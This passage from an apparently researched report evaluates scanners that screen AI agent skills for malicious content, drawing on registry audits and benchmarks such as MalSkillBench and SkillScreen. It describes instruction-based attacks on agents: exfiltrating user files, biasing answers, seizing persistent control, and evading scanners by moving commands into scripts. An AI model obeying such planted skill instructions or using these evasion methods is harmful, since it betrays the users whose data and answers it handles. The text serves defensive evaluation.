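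Two people, one with seven years of experience and one with five, independently labeled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They were to flag a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, for example about privacy, money or tampering with data. Powerful functions alone did not justify a flag. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 69 flags and 111 passes.

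| Scanner | Recall (95% interval) | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based | 61.06% (53–70%) | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 50.74% | 15.46% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 74.84% | 4.62% |

The AI-based scanner found the most skills that reviewers had flagged, while static analysis raised the fewest false alarms. These results don't measure how well each scanner catches malware, because reviewers flagged skills for much more than malice. For example, VirusTotal may have been right to find no malware in a skill that handled private data carelessly.

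The scanners also missed many of the same skills. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. Among the 154 that no scanner flagged, the reviewers' labels imply that 24.16%, or about 37, deserved one. About 35% of the skills that deserved a flag were therefore missed by all three scanners, only slightly less than the share the AI-based scanner missed alone.

The audit is small and covers an unusual group of skills, less than 0.5% of those with three results. All were at least three months old with no later version, so the rates could be quite different for new skills, the ones a registry most needs to check. But the people who labeled the skills had not seen the scan results, so their labels are a better standard than another scanner's verdict.

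### How a majority vote can clear a malicious skill

A registry that gets conflicting results from three scanners might go with the majority. This works well when every scanner can examine the harmful part of a skill, but it can fail badly when only one can.

Suppose a skill for summarizing spreadsheets includes a written instruction to send the user's file to a stranger. An instruction scanner flags the skill. A malware scanner finds no known malicious program, and a code scanner finds no dangerous script, because the skill has no code. Both of these results are correct, but a majority vote of the three scanners would clear the skill, even though only the instruction scanner could detect the problem.

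To put numbers on this, assume that the instruction scanner catches 90% of such skills and that each of the other two flags 2% of all skills for unrelated reasons. If their results are independent, a majority will flag the malicious skill with a probability of

0.9 × (1 − 0.98²) + 0.1 × 0.02² ≈ 0.036, or 3.6%.

Adding two scanners and a majority vote has reduced recall from 90% to under 4%. A registry that counted only complaints about false alarms could still consider the vote a success. If the instruction scanner wrongly flags 10% of harmless skills, the majority vote will wrongly flag only about 0.4%, while acting on any single flag would wrongly flag 13.6%.

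Xiong and Zhang's results show a similar problem in real data. The recalls of their three scanners add up to about 108%, but together the scanners caught only 65% of the skills of concern. The extra 43 percentage points come from skills that more than one scanner caught, so a majority vote would have caught at most 43%, compared with 61% for the AI-based scanner.

A pass should count only for the parts of a skill that the scanner can assess. ClawScan's judge can take this into account, and it doesn't just count votes, since 50 of its 206 malicious verdicts were for skills that none of the three scanners had flagged. But its verdicts then depend heavily on one AI model. The skills.sh rule, which excludes only skills that fail every partner's audit, is even more lenient than a majority vote. Even a skill that passes every audit can be malicious, as one skill in the trojan campaign had passed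 all three.

### When almost every skill has a warning

Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's audit reports in the fall of 2026. SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of skills, and A.I.G did so for 55.2%. For findings of high severity or above, the rates were 50.4% and 28.0%, respectively. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills.

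Such warnings are very weak evidence of malice. Suppose 1% of skills are malicious and SkillSpector reports a finding for every malicious skill. A finding would then raise the estimated chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to only 1.1%. Even a recommendation not to install would raise it to at most 2.2%.

Koc and colleagues stress that SkillSpector's findings are advice about risk, not accusations. This is a fair defense of the findings, since a user may want to know that an honest skill can read email, but a weaker one of recommending against nearly half the registry. ClawHub reduces the problem by giving its own overall status and hiding low-confidence findings. Users can also exclude suspicious skills from its search, but in May that would have removed 38% of the registry, including the Roku controller.

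Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data, and nearly half of these were ordinary uses of an online service. One scanner blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued the key. In another 10% of the findings, the scanner had misclassified ordinary commands in the skill's text as prompt injection. Skills consist largely of commands to an agent, so a scanner that treats a commanding tone as suspicious will keep raising these false alarms.

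A scanner can also give different verdicts on an unchanged skill. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with the same AI model, Qwen3.6, on skills that Liu and colleagues had labeled malicious. SkillSpector changed its verdict at least once on 57.4% of these skills, and A.I.G on 64.3%. The verdicts changed less often on most of the other test sets, and ClawHub may use models that give steadier results.

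No experiment has measured how ClawHub's users respond to its warnings. Koc and colleagues cite research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from their tools. Users who see findings on nine out of ten skills could reasonably do the same, and would then miss the finding that matters.

### Human judgment on disputed skills

Koc and colleagues propose that people label a set of skills chosen to include many disputed cases. Reviewers would separately judge each skill's purpose, actual behavior, access, outside connections and any hidden instructions, and the registry would base its decision on those judgments. This would suit cases like the Roku controller, where the purpose is honest but the disclosure is poor. They describe the plan as a direction, not a commitment.

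Human reviewers also disagree. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95. They judged 34 to be benign and the other 28 to be risky or suspicious. Differences in definitions and evidence may explain part of this. Still, two careful teams reached different conclusions on about 40% of the skills, so a single reviewer's decision shouldn't be final. ClawHub already lets moderators lift a hold after confirming a false positive.

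Reading all 23,702 skills on which Xiong and Zhang's scanners disagreed would be a lot of work, but not impossible. At ten minutes each, it would take one person about 3,950 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Having two people read each skill would double that. Moderators could start with widely downloaded skills and those that can run commands or handle passwords. Xiong and Zhang suggest ordering the review queue by signs that a skill has such powers, once someone has checked how accurate those signs are.

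Reviewing only disputed skills would leave out the 37,842 that no scanner flagged. In the audit, about a quarter of such skills deserved a flag. A registry could estimate how many it is missing by having people read a random sample of the unflagged skills. A 1% sample would be 378 skills and take about 63 hours to read.

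## Benchmarks of scanners on known malicious skills

Because nobody knows how many malicious skills a live registry holds, researchers also test scanners on skills they have already labeled. The best scanner in the most detailed of these tests caught almost every malicious skill. But malicious skills are rare in live registries, so at the same error rates, more than 99% of its alarms there would be false.

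### How scanners reach a verdict

A signature-based scanner compares files with known malware. When ClawHub adopted VirusTotal in early 2026, OpenClaw said the registry would compute a fingerprint of each published skill and look it up in VirusTotal's database. If it found no match, VirusTotal would analyze the files, partly with an AI model. A fingerprint lookup is fast and rarely flags a harmless file, but it can't recognize a skill that someone has edited or newly written. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* reports that OpenClaw acknowledged the limits of malware scanning.

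A rule-based scanner searches a skill for patterns listed as suspicious, such as a command to download and run a program. Some rules require two signs together, such as code that reads a password and also contacts an outside server. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* adds data-flow analysis, which traces where a script sends the information it reads. Rules can catch a new attack if it contains a listed pattern, but harmless skills contain many of the same patterns. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one rule about undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones.

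A model-based scanner uses a language model to read and judge a skill. Many also use rules, and they handle disagreements between the rules and the model differently. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add a finding or raise its severity but can't remove a rule's finding, so turning the model on can only increase false alarms. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, the model reviews the rules' findings and drops those it can't confirm, so false alarms can go up or down. In AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub lists as A.I.G, an AI agent explores the files, looks for problems and then reviews its own findings.

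Scanners can also use rules to choose what a model reads, which saves money. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that sends a model only the passages around a rule match. About two-thirds of the 1,650 skills in the test had no match, so the model never read them, and the total text it read fell by 77%. The scanner caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, compared with 50.4% and 17.4% of the harmless ones for two existing scanners that relied on fixed patterns. But a malicious skill that matches no rule passes without the model reading it.

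### The skills in *MalSkillBench*

*MalSkillBench*, released in June 2026, compares 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from scanners' own test files. An AI model wrote the other 3,214 for the benchmark.

To collect real malicious skills, the researchers started from public reports of attacks on ClawHub, looked for other skills from the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from version histories. Two people with security research experience then reviewed each skill. The collection is narrow. In 607 of the 703 skills (86%), the attacker disguised malware as another program the skill needed, and two accounts published 569 of them. Only 12 skills were written to take control of the agent itself, for example by rewriting its stated purpose. One changed the agent's settings so that every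 later session would run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

The generated skills cover attacks that are rare or absent among the real ones. The researchers defined 108 combinations of where the attack is (in code, in instructions or split between them), what harm it does and how the attacker inserts it. For each combination, a model that no longer refused harmful requests adapted a known attack to fit an ordinary skill. A coding agent then used the skill in an isolated environment while monitoring software recorded the agent's actions. The skill entered the benchmark if the record showed an expected harmful behavior, or if another model, GPT-5.4-mini, was at least 70% confident that one had occurred. If a skill failed, the generating model could revise it up to three times. Two reviewers checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label.

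Code attacks passed this check most often (94.5%), followed by attacks split between code and text (91.9%) and attacks made purely through instructions (75.8%). Instruction-only attacks passed 89.7% of the time when the instruction matched the apparent purpose of the whole skill, but 62.5% of the time when it was in text that a human reader would not normally see. The instructions that worked best were therefore often ones that a reviewer could read in full but would have to judge by their purpose.

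These percentages measure how many skills the researchers accepted, not how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers also accepted an instruction attack if the agent recognized it and refused, because a refusal suggests that the skill contains something malicious. An unknown number of the 1,300 accepted instruction attacks therefore failed to control the agent. Because of these refusals and the repeated tries, 75.8% probably overstates how reliably instruction attacks work. The finding that they work less reliably than code attacks is more secure, since the researchers accepted code attacks only if they produced a harmful action.

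For the harmless set, the researchers took the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. They relied on the registry's screening and the skills' popularity rather than reading each one. A few could still be malicious, since one malicious skill in the early 2026 campaign had thousands of downloads.

### Results for code and for instructions

A scanner by Sentry, an error-tracking software company, had the highest recall. In its full mode, which uses rules and a model, it missed 64 of the 3,944 malicious skills, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills, or nearly one in four.

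| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | Harmless skills flagged | Recall, code attacks | Recall, instruction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) | 46.9% | 18.7% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | – | – |
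| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | – | – |

The last two columns match the overall totals only if they leave out the real samples, so they describe generated attacks. Most scanners did much worse on instruction attacks than on code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard missed fewer than 1% of code attacks but a quarter of instruction attacks. The recall of Cisco's rules, which can't cover every wording, fell by more than half.

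AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model did worst on instructions to put biased or false content into an agent's answers, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them, respectively. These instructions can look like ordinary guidance on what to write.

Instruction attacks are harder for most scanners to detect, but Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of those in *MalSkillBench* and more than 91% of the attacks in every category of harm. These detailed results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the strongest scanner as one that "collapses on prompt-injection and agent-control attacks".

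Sentry's scanner did not get this result simply by flagging more skills, since Cisco's scanner with a model flagged over 500 more harmless skills and still missed about one in six instruction attacks. Sentry's used Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and Tencent's used GPT-5.4-mini, and nobody ran the same model in all three for this benchmark. The difference could therefore come from the scanners' design or from their models.

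### VirusTotal on real and generated attacks

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real samples but only 21.6% of all the malicious skills. That works out to about 618 real samples and about 233 of the other 3,241, or 7%. It did well on the real samples because 609 of them delivered malware, and it caught 99.3% of those. It caught only three of the 33 real samples that stole passwords or access keys directly.

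VirusTotal also had an advantage on the real samples because the researchers had found them through public reports. Antivirus companies had therefore already had a chance to study the same attacks, whereas the generated skills were new to every scanner. VirusTotal (2026) had reported in February that its AI model had identified 314 skills from one of the main accounts as malicious. Its high score shows how well it recognizes a campaign after exposure, which is easier than catching it on the day the skills first appear.

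Copies inflate the effect further, because a scanner that recognizes one package scores a detection for every copy of it. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 real samples, 193 were left, and they judged only 148 of those to be malicious.

Other scanners' scores also depended on the set. Snyk's recall was 77.2% on the real samples, compared with 28.7% overall, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. A registry choosing between VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard would prefer VirusTotal based on the real samples alone, but AI-Infra-Guard based on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is a better guide to attacks that haven't happened yet, but it gives roughly equal weight to many combinations, some of which real attackers may never use.

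### Combining code scanners with prompt-injection filters

A skill contains both code and text, so a registry might combine a code scanner with a filter that looks for prompt injection. *MalSkillBench* tested this with five scanners for ordinary software packages and six filters or related defenses for language models. On their own, these tools either missed most malicious skills or flagged most harmless ones. The package scanner GuardDog, for example, flagged only 49 of the 4,000 harmless skills but caught 15.4% of the malicious ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 3,587 of the harmless ones.

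If a registry blocks a skill when either of two tools flags it, it blocks more harmless skills. Under this rule, OSSGadget paired with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for language models, caught 99.2% of malicious skills but also flagged 96.4% of harmless ones. Requiring both tools to flag a skill reduces false alarms but misses more malicious skills. One pair raised no false alarms this way but caught only 5.0% of malicious skills.

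According to the researchers, neither kind of tool compares the code with the instructions, so both can miss harm that depends on the two together, as in the presentation skill with the backup script. Combining the tools' verdicts doesn't add this comparison.

This convincingly explains some failures, but the tools were also poor at this task. One filter, Attention Tracker, flagged all 7,944 skills, so its verdict carried no information and could not improve any combination. The experiment shows that existing tools of these two kinds combine badly, but it doesn't rule out better combinations of scanners.

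Adding a package scanner and a filter to Sentry's or Tencent's scanner hardly improved the balance between recall and false positives. When all three tools had to agree, the false positive rate fell to 1.2–1.6%, but recall dropped to about 36%.

### Attacks that scanners noticed but didn't block

Yang and colleagues studied the reports and logs behind 3,178 misses by six scanners. They counted misses separately for each model a scanner used. Rule-based modes usually failed to find the harmful part. Model-based scanners often found it but didn't treat it as sufficient reason to block the skill.

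In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the scanner noted the harmful passage and later dismissed it. For example, it found instructions that would bias an agent's valuation of companies but classed them as a compliance issue, not a security threat. The study also tested skill-vetter, a community-written skill that guides an agent through a security review. In 151 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter identified the attack and then dismissed it. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the skill contained no code to carry out the malicious instructions, although an agent can follow them without code.

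A moderator who read the scanner's notes as well as its verdict could have caught some of these attacks. But scanners also produce notes on legitimate skills, and SkillSpector produces notes on about nine in ten skills on ClawHub.

### How many alarms would be right

In *MalSkillBench*, about four in five of the skills that Sentry's full mode flagged were malicious. That share is high only because half of the skills in the benchmark are malicious, whereas the survey by Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious.

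At that rate, Sentry's scanner would catch 0.984 × 160 ≈ 157 malicious skills. The other 99,840 skills would be harmless, and it would flag 937/4,000 of them, or about 23,400. The share of alarms that are right would be

157 / (157 + 23,400) ≈ 0.7%.

A moderator would open about 150 flagged skills for each malicious one. At ten minutes per skill, checking every flagged skill would take about 3,900 hours.

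| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a model | 148 | 36,600 | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 139 | 15,500 | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 46 | 2,050 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

The calculation assumes that each scanner would detect a real registry's malicious skills as well as the benchmark's, that it would flag ordinary skills as often as popular ones, and that the labels are correct. The figure of 160 is probably too low. Even if 1% of skills were malicious, only about 4% of Sentry's alarms would be right.

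VirusTotal's alarms would be correct much more often, about one time in four, but it would miss 125 of the 160 malicious skills. If the registry's malicious skills resembled the real samples in the benchmark, VirusTotal would catch about 141 of them, and 58% of its alarms would be correct.

Both estimates depend on VirusTotal's very low false positive rate, which is the least reliable number in the table and comes from only four false alarms. The harmless skills had also passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so most skills that VirusTotal would flag were probably never in the set. When Koc and colleagues compared scanners across ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of all skills, about 60 times the share expected from the benchmark's rates. Some of those flags were surely correct, but VirusTotal's false positive rate in a real registry could still be many times higher than the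 one in the table.

Sentry's results are more useful if the scanner is used only to choose which skills people review. A registry could then skip reviewing three-quarters of its skills and overlook only about three malicious ones. Requiring three tools to agree performed badly in the benchmark, but it would also be of some use here. It would catch about 58 malicious skills with 1,200 to 1,600 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. A registry with one part-time moderator might reasonably prefer this to Sentry's 23,400 false alarms, even though it would miss about 100 malicious skills.

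### Choosing skills for human review

*SkillScreen* (October 2026) presents a scanner that selects skills for people to read. The scanner is a small language model, with about two billion parameters, trained to score each SKILL.md file for maliciousness. A registry sets a cutoff and sends every skill above it to a human reviewer. The paper aims for a cutoff that would catch 99% of malicious skills, because a single missed attack can harm users.

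They trained and tested the model on *MaliciousSkillBench*, which combines the similarly named *MalSkillBench* with other public sources. It contains 9,740 distinct skills, 7,505 of them malicious. Removing duplicates left 3,430 of the 3,944 malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*.

In one test, the researchers grouped malicious skills with similar text into families and kept the test families out of the training data. *SkillScreen* caught 95.6% of these unfamiliar attacks and flagged 3.3% of the harmless skills. To catch 99%, it had to flag 22.6% of the harmless skills. The 22.6% figure is uncertain (95% interval 13.5% to 37.0%) because the cutoff depends on the few malicious skills that are hardest to recognize.

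The other test used skills from three sources that were absent from the training data. Recall was still 97.3%, but the false positive rate rose to 36.0%. Catching 99% of the malicious skills would have required flagging 50.5% of the harmless ones, and cutoffs chosen in advance on familiar sources flagged 56% to 64% of the harmless skills. A registry that adopted the scanner would also see many harmless skills flagged if its honest authors wrote differently from those in the training data.

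In one of the unfamiliar sources, the harmless and malicious skills come from the same short template and differ only in their commands. *SkillScreen*'s trained model flagged all 90 harmless skills along with the 90 malicious ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, flagged none of the harmless ones. The trained model seems to have reacted to the template's style, whereas GPT-5.5 correctly classified the harmless skills from their commands.

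In the test on unfamiliar families, GPT-5.5 flagged only 0.7% of harmless skills but caught just 72.1% of malicious ones. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 115 malicious skills in the registry of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 670 harmless ones, which a person could check in about 130 hours. *SkillScreen*, with its cutoff for human review, would catch about 158 malicious skills but also flag about 21,400 harmless ones, and reviewers would need nearly 3,600 hours to read them all. Each of the 43 additional malicious skills would thus take about 80 more hours of review to find. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.5's false positive rate is based on only three wrongly flagged skills.

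Using the two in sequence doesn't combine their strengths. If GPT-5.5 checks everything *SkillScreen* flags and makes the final decision, recall is 71.8%, because GPT-5.5 marks as safe most of the attacks it would have missed on its own. Human reviewers in the same position could also dismiss attacks that the scanner had caught. They would see only about one malicious skill in every 136, which could make it hard to stay alert.

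When the researchers moved the commands in 200 malicious skills out of SKILL.md into separate scripts and reworded the surrounding text to sound neutral, *SkillScreen*'s recall at the review cutoff fell from 99.8% to 87.0%. Rewording the text alone had almost no effect. The researchers also trained a version that reads the whole package, which reached 99.0% recall with a false positive rate of 0.33%. But its training and test packages came from the same source, so the result doesn't show that reading the scripts would solve the problem for unfamiliar skills.

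### How far the scores apply elsewhere

Cisco's scanner appears in four benchmarks, with very different results:

| Benchmark | Rules only: recall / false positive rate | With a model: recall / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | 35.6% / 9.6% | 92.7% / 36.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, three sources | 2.5% / 1.1% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 36.1% / 12.0% | 88.1–95.1% / 16.6–17.8% |
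| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% / 55% | 85% / 67% |

Part of the variation comes from how the researchers used the scanner. *MaliciousSkillBench* gave it each skill's main text but not the other files. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if the scanner reported a problem of high or critical severity, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* based the rules-only verdict on the number of alerts. That study also found that adding a small model, Qwen3 8B, made both rates worse. A published recall figure therefore applies only to the setup tested, and a registry that changes the cutoff or the model should measure recall again.

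A scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on the model it uses. On 95 real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' survey, AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% with Qwen3.6, 47.4% with GPT-5.4 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4.

Generated attacks may also make scanners look better than they are, because skills made by the same process tend to resemble one another. Yang and colleagues found that scores were generally lower and varied more on real attacks than on artificial ones. In the test on unfamiliar families, *SkillScreen* missed 3% of the mostly generated skills from *MalSkillBench*, but 27% of the 61 skills from Liu and colleagues' survey. Some of those 61 may have had no harmful text in SKILL.md for it to find.

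Using a model to verify the samples creates another bias. GPT-5.4-mini helped decide which generated instruction attacks entered *MalSkillBench*, so instructions too subtle for it to recognize could have been left out. The remaining attacks would then be easier for other models to recognize. Cisco's and Tencent's scanners used the same model in the benchmark, which should have given them an advantage on instruction attacks. They still did worse than Sentry's, so this advantage cannot explain the ranking.

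Labels from people aren't always consistent. When *MaliciousSkillBench* merged its sources, it excluded all 34 skills that one source had labeled malicious and another harmless. Leaving out disputed skills gives cleaner scores, but a registry still has to decide what to do with them.

The scanners have also changed since June. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of newer versions, tested on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 7.3% to 13.6% of the harmless skills, depending on the model, compared with 15.5% in *MalSkillBench*. Its recall was about the same or a little lower, at 79.8% to 87.5%. The two studies used different skills and models, so the update may not have caused the drop in false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not test Sentry's scanner.

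Skill-vetter, which no registry in the November study used, had the best overall result in that study. With Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. In the registry of 100,000 skills, it would catch about 149 of the 160 malicious ones and raise about 6,300 false alarms. That is roughly a quarter of the false alarms Sentry would raise, but still about 42 for every malicious skill caught.

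Skill-vetter's instructions are ordinary text, so the researchers tried to improve them by adding guidance on the mistakes they had found. With GPT-5.4, on a new sample from *MalSkillBench*, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 among 150 harmless skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones. On a benchmark not used to find those mistakes, the same additions cut GPT-5.4's misses from 52 to 32 of 154 malicious skills, but Qwen3.6's misses rose from 109 to 114.
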